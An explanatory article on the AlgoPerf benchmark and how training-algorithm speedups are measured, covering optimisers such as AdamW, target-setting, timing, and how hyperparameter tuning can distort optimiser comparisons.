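# Measuring algorithmic progress in neural network training: AlgoPerf and the difficulty of identifying real speedups

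## Training algorithms and what it means to speed them up

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training is the search for parameter values that make the function's outputs fit a collection of examples, and a training algorithm is the procedure for this search. Researchers publish new training algorithms every year, usually with evidence that they outperform the ones most people use. AlgoPerf is a benchmark for checking such claims under common rules.

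### How a network trains

A loss function scores how badly the network does on an example: the further the output is from the right answer, the larger the number. Training lowers the average loss over all $n$ examples,

$$f(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f_i(\theta),$$

where $\theta$ is the list of all parameters and $f_i(\theta)$ is the loss on example $i$. The gradient of $f$ is a list of slopes, one per parameter, each giving how fast the loss rises as that parameter grows. Moving every parameter a little way against its slope lowers the loss. Going through the whole dataset for a single move would be wasteful, so the computer draws a batch of examples, works out the gradient on that batch alone, and updates the parameters. One such update is a step, and a training run repeats it many thousands of times. In its plainest form this is stochastic gradient descent, or SGD:

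$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \eta_t\, g_t.$$

Here $g_t$ is the batch gradient at step $t$ and $\eta_t$ is the learning rate, which sets how far the parameters move.

The learning rate is often the setting that matters most. Mark Schmidt's *2026 ICML Tutorial*, given at the International Conference on Machine Learning, explains the trade-off in choosing it using a number $L$, which bounds how quickly the gradient can change as the parameters change. With exact gradients, any learning rate below $2/L$ is guaranteed to lower the loss. A rate far below that makes slow progress, and one above it may overshoot and raise the loss. For a neural network, no single $L$ holds for all parameter values, and the safe rate changes during training.

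Practitioners vary the learning rate according to a schedule. Warmup starts it small and raises it over the early steps, when the loss can curve very sharply. A decay schedule then lowers it, often along a cosine curve, $\eta_t = \tfrac{1}{2}\eta_{\max}\left(1+\cos(\pi t/T)\right)$, where $\eta_{\max}$ is the peak rate and $T$ is the total number of steps (this version leaves out warmup). Because the formula depends on $T$, practitioners must choose the length of the run before it begins.

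The aim of training is a network that does well on new examples. A network can fit its training examples so closely that it does worse on new ones, which is called overfitting. To detect this, practitioners hold some examples back and measure the error on them, called the validation error. Training error and validation error can rank methods differently. Dahl, Schneider and colleagues (2023) trained one image classifier with two optimisers in *Benchmarking Neural Network Training Algorithms*, the paper that introduced AlgoPerf. The optimiser that reached the lower training loss ended with the higher error on held-out images, 4.1% against 3.8%. AlgoPerf therefore times how long a run takes to reach a given validation result, and ignores how fast the training loss falls. Measures against overfitting are called regularisation. The most important one here is weight decay, which shrinks every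 parameter by a small fraction at each step.

### Momentum and AdamW

Batch gradients are noisy, and the loss usually curves steeply in some directions and gently in others. Momentum helps with both by letting past gradients carry over:

$$u_t = \gamma\, u_{t-1} + g_t, \qquad \theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \eta_t\, u_t.$$

The vector $u_t$ starts at zero and accumulates gradients, and $\gamma$, commonly 0.9, is the fraction of the old total kept at each step. If the gradient stays constant at $g$, $u_t$ grows towards $g/(1-\gamma)$, which is ten times $g$ when $\gamma = 0.9$. If the gradient flips back and forth, successive contributions largely cancel. Choi, Shallue and colleagues (2019) use this form of the rule in *On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning* and point out that it reduces to plain SGD when $\gamma = 0$.

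Momentum SGD applies one learning rate to every parameter. Adam, an optimiser from 2014, rescales the step for each parameter separately, and AdamW is Adam with a repaired form of weight decay. *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) describes AdamW as the default in many current software frameworks. It is the method that new optimisers usually have to beat. For each parameter it keeps two running averages:

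$$m_t = m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\,(g_t - m_{t-1}), \qquad v_t = v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\,(g_t^2 - v_{t-1}),$$

$$\hat m_t = \frac{m_t}{1-\beta_1^t}, \qquad \hat v_t = \frac{v_t}{1-\beta_2^t},$$

$$\theta_t = \theta_{t-1} - \eta_t\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon} - \eta_t\,\lambda\,\theta_{t-1}.$$

All operations apply to each parameter separately. Here $m_t$ is the average of recent gradients, and $v_t$ is the average of their squares. The settings $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$, by default 0.9 and 0.999, control how slowly older gradients lose weight in the two averages. Both averages start at zero and would be too small early on, so the division in the second line corrects them. The constant $\epsilon$, by default $10^{-8}$, prevents division by zero, and $\lambda$ is the strength of the weight decay.

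The ratio in the last line largely determines how far each parameter moves. On the first step $\hat m_1 = g_1$ and $\sqrt{\hat v_1} = |g_1|$, so (ignoring $\epsilon$ and the decay) every parameter moves up or down by exactly the learning rate, whatever the size of its gradient. Later, a parameter whose gradients agree from step to step moves by nearly the full learning rate, and one whose gradients keep changing sign hardly moves. Multiplying the loss by ten makes momentum SGD's steps ten times as long but leaves AdamW's practically unchanged. AdamW needs extra memory to store two additional numbers for every parameter.

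Many implementations of Adam applied weight decay indirectly, by adding a penalty $\tfrac{\lambda}{2}\|\theta\|^2$ to the loss. This is equivalent to weight decay for plain SGD once $\lambda$ is rescaled by the learning rate, but not for Adam, which divides the penalty's gradient by $\sqrt{\hat v_t}$ along with the rest of the gradient. As a result, parameters with large gradients shrink less than others. In *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, Loshchilov and Hutter (2017) moved the decay outside the division and reported a 15% relative improvement in test error on image datasets.

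The effect of $\lambda$ also depends on the version of AdamW. The learning rate multiplies the decay term in the form above, which is now common, but not in Loshchilov and Hutter's original version. With a learning rate of 0.001 and a $\lambda$ of 0.1, weight decay shrinks the parameters by one part in ten thousand per step in the form above and by a tenth per step in the original. Customary values of $\lambda$ differ too. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives 0.1 as typical for large language models, while *Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* gives 0.01 as a frequent choice. A paper that reports a comparison only "against AdamW" therefore leaves both the version and the value of $\lambda$ unspecified.

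AlgoPerf's baseline is NAdamW, a close relative of Adam that blends $m_t$ with the newest gradient once more before taking the step. According to the equations in *A Rod Flow Model for Adam at the Edge of Stability* (2026), this raises that gradient's weight from 0.1 to 0.19 when $\beta_1 = 0.9$.

These formulas are optimisers, rules that turn gradients into parameter changes. The values set before the run (the peak learning rate, the length of warmup, $\beta_1$, $\beta_2$, $\epsilon$, $\lambda$) are hyperparameters. Dahl and colleagues use "training algorithm" in a broad sense that includes the optimiser, its schedule, its regularisation, the method of selecting data for each batch and the procedure for choosing the hyperparameters. A speedup can come from any of these, and a paper about a new optimiser may well change more than one.

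### What a speedup buys, and two meanings of progress

Suppose a new training algorithm reaches the same validation error as the old one in half the time on the same machines. Its users can halve their compute costs, or they can spend the same amount and use the freed hours for a larger model, more data, a longer run or more exploratory experiments, all of which can improve results, as Dahl and colleagues note. The value of the second option is harder to estimate in advance because it depends on how much the error still falls with further training and on whether a speedup measured on the old model persists on a larger one.

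"Algorithmic progress" has a narrow sense and a much broader one. In the narrow sense, which AlgoPerf measures, the model, dataset and target stay fixed, only the training algorithm changes, and progress is the ratio of the two training times. In the broad sense, only the capability stays fixed. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) defines progress as the fall over time in the computation needed to train a model to a given level of capability or, conversely, as the rise in capability at a given training budget. Everything else may change between the two models, including the architecture, the data, the balance between model size and amount of data, and the optimiser.

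Much of algorithmic progress in the broad sense has nothing to do with optimisers. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) catalogues 36 separate innovations in the initial training of two language models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the gain it estimates for 2017 to 2023 to replacing an older architecture with the transformer and better balancing model size and data. Neither change could be an AlgoPerf entry, because entrants may not change the model.

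AlgoPerf measures time in seconds on fixed hardware, while field-wide studies count arithmetic operations, so an optimiser that needs fewer operations but runs them inefficiently could look good by operation count and poor on AlgoPerf. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that a given capability takes 3 to 60 times less computation each year. Those estimates describe progress across the whole field, not the contribution of optimisers alone.

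### Many methods and no agreed winner

Even the narrow quantity has proved hard to measure. In *Descending through a Crowded Valley*, Schmidt, Schneider and Hennig (2020) listed more than a hundred deep learning optimisers and over 20 families of schedules. They tested fifteen of the most popular optimisers on eight tasks, with four schedules and four tuning budgets, producing 53,760 training curves. The optimisers' rankings varied by task. None was a statistically clear winner, and newer methods did not consistently beat Adam. Trying several optimisers at their default settings worked about as well as carefully tuning a single one. Schmidt, Schneider and Hennig concluded that "there are now enough optimizers" and that research should aim at larger improvements.

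That null result could mean either that the methods hardly differ or that the test could not detect their differences. The tasks were small, and the longest took about five and a half hours on a single graphics processor that was already old at the time. Dahl and colleagues caution that findings at that size do not always hold for larger models. They add that the testers chose the hyperparameter ranges themselves, whereas someone entering their own method in a contest would have tried to make it perform at its best.

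Dahl and colleagues argued that the field could not identify which of its existing training algorithms were best, let alone which new ideas were promising. Most methods were published with claims of significant benefits, but the vast majority of practitioners never used them. Part of the trouble is that the paper introducing a method is usually also the main source of data on its merits, and its authors control the baseline, the established method they compare it against. Independent comparisons come later, and a method's supporters can always find fault with the set-up.

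So people use popularity in place of evidence, which is circular, because they hesitate to adopt methods that others have not adopted. For example, according to the *2026 ICML Tutorial*, reviewers rejected the AdamW paper three times, and the final decision relied on how many other groups had by then found that the method worked.

In a 2026 tutorial, Mark Schmidt still concludes that attempts to improve on Adam have "mostly failed" and that progress seems slow or stalled. Yet he counts Muon, a 2024 optimiser that grew out of a public contest to train a small language model quickly, among the methods that have changed practice. Some new methods evidently work, but the field has lacked a reliable way to identify them before everyone has tried them.

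AlgoPerf is a benchmark for comparing training algorithms on fixed hardware. It was developed by the Algorithms Working Group of MLCommons, an engineering consortium that also runs MLPerf Training, which mainly compares hardware and software systems. The 2023 design had eight workloads, each a complete training task with its own dataset, model, loss function, error measure and target value, in areas from speech recognition and translation to the reconstruction of MRI scans. The first competition opened on 28 November 2023, with a closing date of 28 March 2024 and a prize pool of $50,000. *Accelerating Neural Network Training* (Kasimbeg, Schneider and colleagues, 2025) reports that it drew 18 submissions from 10 teams and that scoring them took roughly 4,000 training runs. Distributed Shampoo won under one set of tuning rules and Schedule-Free AdamW under the other. *Towards Easier-to-Tune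 Training Algorithms* (Kasimbeg, Khaled and colleagues, 2026) presented the results for version 1 of the benchmark in September 2026. That round used newer processors, added a language model as a ninth workload and had 13 submissions, each with one fixed configuration for all nine tasks. Schedule-Free AdamW again came first.

The design responds to three difficulties that Dahl and colleagues demonstrated experimentally. First, two validation curves can cross several times during training, so which run is faster depends on the target chosen. Second, a small change to a network's architecture can reverse the ranking of two optimisers. Third, an optimiser such as AdamW is fully specified only once its hyperparameters are set, so every comparison is between particular tuned versions, and a carelessly tuned baseline is enough to make a new method look fast.

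## Deciding when training is finished and how to time it

Claiming that one method trains faster than another requires defining when training is finished. Most papers on new training algorithms skip this step and plot the error of the new method and a baseline over time, leaving readers to see which curve is lower. Dahl and colleagues used two ordinary training runs to show why such a plot is little help in deciding which method is faster.

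Both runs trained ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer image classifier, on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They ended at validation errors of 24.0% and 24.4%, and their error curves crossed several times on the way. Some crossings could be noise, because validation error fluctuates from one measurement to the next. To rule that out, the team also plotted the lowest error each run had reached so far. Those curves also crossed repeatedly, even with the early part of training left out. One run led for much of the plot and the other overtook it near the end, so which run is ahead depends on when they are compared.

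Both runs in the pair used AdamW, with different batch sizes and warmup lengths, and each ranked among the 20 best in a tuning study of 100 runs. Dahl and colleagues say that among the top dozen runs of almost any of their larger studies, it is easy to find pairs that cross several times.

Even when one curve stays below the other throughout, it is hard to see from the plot how much faster the better run is. The speedup is the ratio of the times at which the two curves reach the same error, so it has to be read horizontally, but readers notice the vertical gap. Late in training the curves are nearly flat, so a small vertical gap can correspond to many hours. As a result, papers have tended to be vague about speedups. The paper that introduced Amos, an optimiser later entered in AlgoPerf, described its loss as "always significantly lower" after the first 30% of training, without giving a speedup.

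Reducing each curve to a single number by taking the area under it gives too much weight to the early phase of training. Practitioners rarely care about improvements that affect only that phase. Suppose run A drops to 30% error almost at once and stays there, while run B sits at 60% for the first three tenths of training and then at 24% for the rest. The average error is 30% for A and about 35% for B, so A has the smaller area even though B produced the better network.

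AlgoPerf's fixed validation targets avoid this. A run's time-to-target is how long it takes to first reach the target, and it counts as infinite if the time limit expires first. Dahl and colleagues concede that any target is somewhat arbitrary, and for that reason want it agreed on before the comparison starts. They want it close to the best result that standard methods reliably achieve, since an easy target would again favor methods that start fast.

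### One optimiser that looks faster than itself

A shared target also deals with the less visible problem of people tuning their runs for different goals. Some want the lowest error they can get, and others want to reach a given error quickly. Dahl and colleagues measured the effect of this difference by comparing AdamW with itself.

They tuned AdamW for ResNet-50 twice, once for runs of 186,666 steps and once for runs of 233,333, which is 25% longer. They tried the same 100 hyperparameter settings each time, and the same setting won. The winning runs therefore differed only in their length and in the cosine schedule, which stretches to fit it. They then repeated each winning run with 20 random seeds (the numbers that fix chance elements such as the starting parameters). The errors ranged from 22.4% to 23.0% depending on the seed, with a median of 22.7% for the short runs and 22.6% for the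 long ones. The extra steps lowered the median error by 0.1 percentage points, which is hard to detect against that much variation between seeds.

On a plot, however, the long run looks slow because its cosine schedule lowers the learning rate more gradually. After 140,000 steps, the short run is three quarters of the way through its schedule, and its learning rate has fallen to about 15% of the peak. The long run is only 60% of the way through and still at about 35% (both figures ignore warmup). Runs with a decay schedule usually reach their best error near the end, once the learning rate is small, so the long run takes more steps to reach its best error.

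Now suppose the long run is a published baseline, tuned for the lowest error over a generous number of steps, and the short run is a new method. The new method appears to match the baseline in 20% fewer steps, although the algorithm is no better. Dahl and colleagues expect many published results to resemble the long run, because researchers who compete on error have no reason to look for the shortest schedule that works. Intermediate checkpoints of language models are misleading for the same reason. When everyone instead tries to reach the same target as fast as possible, every entrant has an incentive to shorten the schedule.

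Fixing a target and a time limit makes the benchmark somewhat less realistic, because entrants know both beforehand. In their analysis of the first competition, Kasimbeg and colleagues point out that an entrant can learn a good deal from these about how long to train and what error is achievable, which nobody knows on a new problem.

### How the organisers set a target

The 2023 procedure is mechanical once the search ranges are in place. For each workload, Dahl and colleagues did the following:

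1. They fixed the longest time an entrant may take, from about 2 hours for predicting clicks on advertisements to 28 hours for one of the speech recognisers. They had aimed for a total of 100 hours over the eight workloads, and the published limits add up to about 116.
2. They gave their own target-setting runs three quarters of that time.
3. They ran four standard optimisers: AdamW, NAdamW, Heavy Ball (the momentum method described earlier) and Nesterov, a variant of momentum. Each got 200 settings, drawn from broad ranges that were the same for every workload.
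4. They took the best of the 800 runs by validation result and repeated it with 20 new random seeds.
5. They made the median of those 20 results the target.

The winning configuration was repeated because the best of 800 noisy runs probably owes something to luck. On ResNet-50, the winner was a Heavy Ball run with an error of 22.53%. Its repeats ranged from 22.48% to 22.75%, and their median of 22.57% became the target. On DeepSpeech, one of the two speech recognisers, the winning run got 11.4% of words wrong, while the repeats ranged from 11.3% to 17.1%. Because the target is a median, half the repeats missed it or only just met it in the time they had. Entrants get a third more time than the target-setting runs did, so they can be slow on one workload if they make up for it on another.

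The ResNet-50 target beats the 24.7% error that the original ResNet paper reported for its most similar set-up, but falls well short of the 20.2% that a later recipe reached with about 2.7 times as much training. Dahl and colleagues know of no other general procedure to compare with theirs, and they acknowledge that it involved human judgement. They found the search ranges by trial and error, and in several cases adjusted them after looking at published results on similar tasks. They suggest that future rounds could feed winning entries back into the procedure, so that the targets tighten as methods improve.

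Before the first competition closed, the organisers cut the time limits for both speech workloads by 40% while making the targets only slightly easier. They also dropped the 2023 design's required second target, which was measured on a separate test set. Kasimbeg and colleagues acknowledge that scoring on validation results alone ignores the difficulty of generalising to data that differ from those used to choose the settings.

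### Why AlgoPerf counts seconds

Many optimiser papers measure training time in steps, which is convenient because a step count does not depend on the machine. Step counts are comparable as long as every method does about the same amount of work per step, but AlgoPerf entrants may define a step however they like. They can choose their own batch size, compute extra derivatives, or reuse a batch while the processor waits for the next one. Counting gradient computations fails for similar reasons.

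An optimiser's score can depend heavily on whether training is measured in steps or in time. SAM, an optimiser that looks for parameter values around which the loss stays low, took 1.5 to 2 times as long per step as AdamW. Dahl and colleagues scored eight optimisers on a scale where 1 means fastest on every workload. SAM came third by steps with 0.73, ahead of AdamW with 0.60, but it scored only 0.12 by time, while AdamW's score barely changed. The comparison is somewhat harsh on SAM, because the team had fitted its learning-rate schedule to the number of steps and not to the time limit, but they doubt that a better schedule would close such a large gap.

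Measuring training time in seconds also has drawbacks. Every entry has to be timed on the same machine, which in 2023 was a server with eight Nvidia V100 GPUs, and if a later round uses new hardware, old entries have to be rerun for comparison. Even the organisers found timing everything on the official server burdensome, so they did most of their baseline runs on Google's own chips and estimated the official times by running a fifth of the steps on the server.

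Training time also depends on an algorithm's implementation as well as its design. Adafactor, an optimiser designed to save memory, should take about as long per step as AdamW, but on several workloads the team's version took 10–20% longer, for reasons they could not find. This slowdown pushed it past the time limit on a couple of targets that it would have reached in the same number of steps as AdamW, so it scored 0.24 when measured by time, compared with 0.48 when measured by steps.

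Idle hardware can distort the comparison in the opposite direction. On three of the eight workloads in 2023, the server took much longer to prepare batches than to compute gradients and update the parameters. An optimiser that needs more computation per step can do the extra work while the next batch is being prepared, adding little or no time. This is a real advantage on a machine with a slow data pipeline, but it disappears once the pipeline is sped up. Dahl and colleagues wanted fewer such workloads for this reason.

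Seconds are still the better unit for AlgoPerf's purpose, because users of training algorithms pay for machine time. Step counts can help show why a method is slow. If it needs few steps but many seconds, it may only need better code.

### Moving the target

Results from the two competitions help show how much the choice of targets affects the outcome. In the first competition, only one of the eleven algorithms (counting the baseline) tested under the rules that allow several settings per workload reliably reached the ResNet-50 target. That algorithm, Generalized Adam, used 97% of the allowed time. Distributed Shampoo, NadamP and the baseline each reached the target in at least one of five repeated studies, but an algorithm must reach it in three to get a valid time. None of the six algorithms tested under the stricter rules, which allow no outside tuning, reached it.

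Kasimbeg and colleagues suggest that the search ranges used for target-setting may have suited this much-studied workload unusually well. The 2023 figures support this. Heavy Ball set the target at 22.57%, and no other optimiser matched it. The best of 200 runs with each reached 22.66% for Nesterov, 22.70% for NAdamW and 23.03% for AdamW. Most entrants in the competition built on Adam, and they could try only five settings, compared with 200 in target-setting. Generalized Adam could switch between Adam-style updates and SGD with momentum, which may well be why it succeeded. Even Heavy Ball did not reach the target reliably when Dahl and colleagues restricted it to 20 settings, drawn from ranges meant to serve all eight workloads.

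The effect on the ranking was limited. Without ResNet-50, Generalized Adam drops from third place to sixth, while Distributed Shampoo stays first. In the 2026 round, the ResNet-50 target was still 22.57%, and none of the 13 entries reached it, so the workload used computing time without helping to rank them.

With an all-or-nothing target, a near miss also counts as a failure, so Kasimbeg and colleagues recalculated the 2026 round's ranking with easier targets. Relaxing the targets by 10% means multiplying error targets by 1.1 and accuracy targets by 0.9. Muon had one version in PyTorch and one in JAX, the two software frameworks that AlgoPerf supports. The PyTorch version rose from sixth place to first when the targets were relaxed by 12%.

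With targets 10% easier, the ranking changed again, with the JAX version of Schedule-Free AdamW first and Muon fourth. The table gives the places of seven of the 13 entries under the official rules, with targets 10% easier, and with training measured in steps instead of seconds. AdEMAMix is AdamW with a second, much slower average of past gradients. One of its two entries used a setting that practically switched off this second average, so it was in effect a well-tuned AdamW.

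| Entry | Official place | Targets 10% easier | Steps, not seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule-Free AdamW, version 2 (PyTorch) | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| AdEMAMix, in effect AdamW (PyTorch) | 2 | 7 | 2 |
| Schedule-Free AdamW, version 1 (PyTorch) | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| NAdamW baseline (JAX) | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Schedule-Free AdamW, version 2 (JAX) | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Muon (PyTorch) | 6 | 4 | 5 |
| AdEMAMix (PyTorch) | 12 | 2 | 11 |

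The large jumps come mostly from runs that narrowly missed the official targets. Muon reached four of the nine official targets and six of the relaxed ones, and the genuine AdEMAMix went from three to seven. Scores changed less than rankings. The official winner fell to third even though its score rose slightly, from 0.57 to 0.61.

Relaxing targets by the same percentage makes some workloads much easier than others. The NAdamW baseline needed about 75% of its original time to reach the relaxed target in language modelling, but only about 5% in click prediction, where a run reaches a 10% higher loss almost immediately. On click prediction, the relaxed ranking therefore measures the fast start that a demanding target is supposed to discount, so the relaxed ranking should not be treated as the more accurate one.

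The experiment with two step budgets also suggests caution about the relaxed ranking, because the entrants prepared their runs for the official targets. An entrant aiming for an easier target could have used a shorter schedule and lowered the learning rate sooner. The relaxed ranking probably favours methods that make good progress without a decay schedule, as Schedule-Free AdamW is designed to do. A fair test of easier targets would require announcing them first and then letting everyone tune again. Still, it is hard to have much confidence in the exact order of the top six or seven when a 10% change in the targets can rearrange it this much.

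Scoring by steps instead of seconds made far less difference. When Kasimbeg and colleagues used the median number of steps to the target, the top four stayed in order and no entry moved by more than one place. The JAX version of Muon, which has slow steps, went from tenth to ninth. The rescoring could not have shown much, because a run that hit the time limit still counted as a failure, even if it was making good progress per step. Of the 117 combinations of 13 entries and nine workloads, 61 ended without reaching the target, so more than half of the results were failures under either measure. SAM's score could change so much in 2023 because Dahl and colleagues had let it run for as many steps as AdamW, however long that took. Kasimbeg and colleagues say that a proper comparison would need runs up to a fixed number of steps, which the 2026 round did not collect. Even then, a step would not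 use the same amount of data for every entry, since entrants choose their own batch sizes.

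## How tuning can make a new optimiser look faster than it is

Even with an agreed target and a standard machine, experimenters must still choose which version of each optimiser to run. Dahl and colleagues treat most training algorithms as templates that nobody can run until the hyperparameters have values, so experiments can compare only particular instances. Choi and colleagues define an optimiser as an update rule plus the list of hyperparameters its user tunes. By that definition, Adam with the default $\epsilon$ and Adam with a tuned $\epsilon$ are different optimisers.

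An optimiser's hyperparameter values can matter more than its update formula. *Full Fine-Tuning is not the Problem* (2026) reports experiments on adapting CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to new tasks using very few examples. Adam reached 15.0% accuracy with a learning rate of $10^{-4}$ and 76.1% with $10^{-6}$. Anyone who saw only the first result would conclude that Adam does not work. This is an extreme case, and it concerns accuracy, not speed.

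It would be convenient to find one good set of values and use it everywhere. Dahl and colleagues checked how much this would cost by trying 100 settings of each of four optimisers on the eight AlgoPerf workloads. Let $\text{val}(w,h)$ be the validation result of setting $h$ on workload $w$, and let $\text{val}_H(w)$ be the best result that any of the 100 settings achieved there. The cost of sharing one setting is then

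$$\Phi(H) = \min_{h \in H}\ \max_{w}\ \left|\frac{\text{val}(w,h)-\text{val}_H(w)}{\text{val}_H(w)}\right|.$$

They compared each setting with the best one for each workload, and chose the setting whose largest loss was smallest. That loss was 17% for NAdamW, 20% for AdamW, 23% for Nesterov and 24% for Heavy Ball. For AdamW, the worst case was the Conformer speech recogniser, which got 9.4% of words wrong with the shared setting and 7.8% with its own best one. These figures include some noise, because the team ran each setting only once. Still, losses this large are a good reason to tune for each workload, which makes the tuning method part of what an experiment compares.

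### One optimiser, two search spaces

The usual way to tune is to choose a range for each hyperparameter, draw settings from those ranges, run them all and keep the best. The ranges make up the search space. Dahl and colleagues tested how much the search space alone can change a result by giving AdamW two of them:

- The narrow space had learning rates from 0.0002 to 0.005 and weight decays from 0.02 to 0.5, with $\beta_1$ fixed at 0.9.
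- The broad space had learning rates from 0.000005 to 0.02, weight decays from 0.000005 to 2, and values of $\beta_1$ from 0 to 0.999.

They ran 100 settings from each space on every workload. To simulate a budget of 20 trials, they picked 20 of the 100 finished runs at random and recorded the best, repeating this 1,000 times. They did the same for five trials. The table gives the median result on four workloads (error rates in per cent, so lower is better).

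| Workload | Narrow, 20 trials | Broad, 20 trials | Narrow, 5 trials | Broad, 5 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 (images) | 23.3 | 24.3 | 23.4 | 26.8 |
| Vision Transformer (images) | 22.0 | 23.6 | 22.3 | 24.7 |
| Conformer (speech) | 7.6 | 8.1 | 7.8 | 9.0 |
| DeepSpeech (speech) | 11.3 | 12.1 | 11.5 | 13.1 |

The narrow space gave better results on all eight workloads at both budgets. The broad space contains the narrow one, so with enough trials it would do at least as well, but it spreads a small number of trials too thinly. Settings are drawn uniformly on a logarithmic scale, and on that scale the narrow ranges for learning rate and weight decay together cover only about a tenth of the area of the broad ones. Twenty draws from the broad space therefore put about two settings in the narrow region, and five draws miss it entirely about 60% of the time.

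Both spaces look reasonable to someone who has not seen the results. Dahl and colleagues point out that a narrow range might even have seemed riskier, since it rules out very small weight decays. A researcher who tuned a new method over the narrow space and the baseline over the broad one could report a clear improvement on ResNet-50 even if the methods were identical. Readers would have trouble noticing, because papers do not routinely report their search spaces.

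The choice of which hyperparameters to tune can also make one optimiser look faster than another. In the 2023 baseline experiments, where a score of 1 means fastest on every workload, NAdamW scored 0.85 and AdamW 0.60 when the team tuned $\beta_1$ for both. With $\beta_1$ fixed at 0.9, both scored 0.60, so NAdamW's lead depended on tuning $\beta_1$. Scores also depended on which values the team tried. The two momentum methods, Nesterov and Heavy Ball, scored zero with ordinary search ranges but about 0.23 when the team instead used a list of 20 settings that had worked well on at least one of the workloads.

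### Unequal effort

Suppose that 5% of the settings in a search space are good and the rest are useless. The chance that $n$ independent random trials include at least one good setting is

$$1 - 0.95^n,$$

which is 92% for 50 trials and 23% for five. Now take a single optimiser, give it two names, and tune it for 50 trials under the first name and five under the second. The first version will find a good setting while the second fails about 71% of the time. The opposite happens about 2% of the time, and otherwise they tie.

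Assuming a sharp line between good and useless settings simplifies the arithmetic, but the conclusion holds without it. If all 55 trials come from the same search space, each is equally likely to be the best, so the version with 50 trials has a 50/55 (91%) chance of winning. The table above shows how large the resulting gap can be. On ResNet-50, AdamW with the broad search space had a median error of 26.8% after five trials and 24.3% after 20.

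Giving two optimisers the same number of tuning trials does not guarantee a fair comparison. The hyperparameter search ranges for one may be based on years of experience while those for the other are a guess, and an optimiser with more hyperparameters has more combinations to explore. Differences like these were central to several well-known disputes about optimisers.

### Adam against momentum

Wilson, Roelofs and colleagues (2017) argued in *The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning* that networks trained with Adam and other adaptive methods do worse on new examples than those trained with plain SGD or momentum. They built a simple classification problem on which SGD makes no errors on new examples while Adam does little better than guessing. They also compared the methods on four real tasks. On CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled photographs, SGD had a test error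 of 7.65%, and the best adaptive method, RMSProp (a forerunner of Adam), had 9.60%.

They tuned every method with reasonable care. They tried at least five initial learning rates for each, extended the range if the best one lay at its edge, and tuned how the learning rate decayed. They left everything else at its default value because a full search would have taken too much compute and these two settings had mattered most.

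Choi and colleagues objected that the defaults ruled out the most useful versions of Adam. Their argument starts from the Adam step, $\eta\,\hat m_t/(\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon)$. If the user sets the learning rate to $\eta = \epsilon\,\eta'$, the step becomes

$$\eta'\,\frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}/\epsilon + 1},$$

and as $\epsilon$ grows, this approaches $\eta'\hat m_t$. The separate rescaling of each parameter disappears, and what remains is momentum, apart from a factor that the learning-rate schedule can absorb. Adam therefore contains momentum as a special case, and a perfectly tuned Adam cannot do worse. Wilson and colleagues had left $\epsilon$ out of their theoretical example as well.

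Perhaps nobody finds such settings in practice, so Choi and colleagues tested this using the code that Wilson and colleagues had released. With the original tuning, they reproduced the original result that RMSProp and Adam did worse on CIFAR-10. When they also tuned momentum and $\epsilon$, all four optimisers reached nearly the same test error. In their own set-up, tuning the learning-rate schedule was enough to remove the difference. This is strong evidence because they reproduced the disputed ranking and then eliminated it by changing only the tuning.

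The values needed were far from the defaults. Across four workloads, the best $\epsilon$ varied by ten orders of magnitude. The best ResNet-50 result in these experiments, 77.1% accuracy, came from NAdam with an $\epsilon$ of 9,475, while the usual default is $10^{-8}$. The optimisers still differed in speed after good tuning. On a transformer language model, Adam needed 60% as many steps as momentum to reach the target.

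The general claim about adaptive methods failed, but none of this refutes what Wilson and colleagues measured. Someone who tunes only the learning rate and its decay may still do better with SGD on that CIFAR-10 network.

Choi and colleagues chose a separate search space for each optimiser and task, often after preliminary experiments, and used up to 100 trials. Two studies from 2020 considered users with less prior knowledge. Schmidt and colleagues asked which optimisers work well when the user doesn't know in advance which values suit the task. They gave each optimiser a single search space for all tasks, based on what its inventors had written, and found no clear winner. Sivaprasad and colleagues, whose work Dahl and colleagues summarise, showed that the ranking of optimisers on one task can change with the number of trials. They proposed that anyone who publishes an optimiser should also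 publish a distribution from which users can draw settings on any task, which would make the optimiser close to a complete method instead of a template.

### Rectified Adam and warmup

Adam often needs warmup, and the warmup length is another hyperparameter to tune. In *On the Variance of the Adaptive Learning Rate and Beyond*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2019) argued that Adam needs warmup because its early estimate of the gradients' typical size is based on few gradients. The estimate is therefore unreliable, and the factor by which Adam rescales each step can vary enormously. Their optimiser, Rectified Adam (RAdam), replaces warmup by multiplying each step by a correction that starts small and grows as the estimate improves.

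RAdam clearly beat Adam without warmup, for example reaching 67.6% accuracy on ImageNet against 66.5%. Liu and colleagues claimed only that it performed similarly to Adam with warmup. On three translation tasks, RAdam's BLEU scores (a measure of translation quality) were 34.76 against Adam's 34.66, 28.48 against 28.56, and 27.27 against 27.03. They claimed instead that RAdam needs less tuning, because it has no warmup length to choose and tolerates a wider range of learning rates.

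Ma and Yarats (2019), in *On the Adequacy of Untuned Warmup for Adaptive Optimization*, answered mainly by reading the formula. RAdam's correction at step $t$ is

$$r_t=\sqrt{\frac{c(\rho_t)}{c(\rho_\infty)}},\qquad c(\rho)=\frac{(\rho-2)(\rho-4)}{\rho},\qquad \rho_t=\rho_\infty-\frac{2t\beta_2^t}{1-\beta_2^t},\qquad \rho_\infty=\frac{2}{1-\beta_2}-1.$$

RAdam's correction depends only on the step number and $\beta_2$, not on the gradients, so all its values are known before training starts. For any practical $\beta_2$, RAdam amounts to four steps of momentum followed by Adam with a fixed warmup schedule.

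They also disputed the explanation. The rescaling factor varies most on the first step, yet the size of that step always equals the learning rate. They argued that the problem is instead that the early steps are too large. In a simulation that started at a minimum of the loss, the typical step later settled at about 0.15 times the learning rate, so the first step was more than six times as large.

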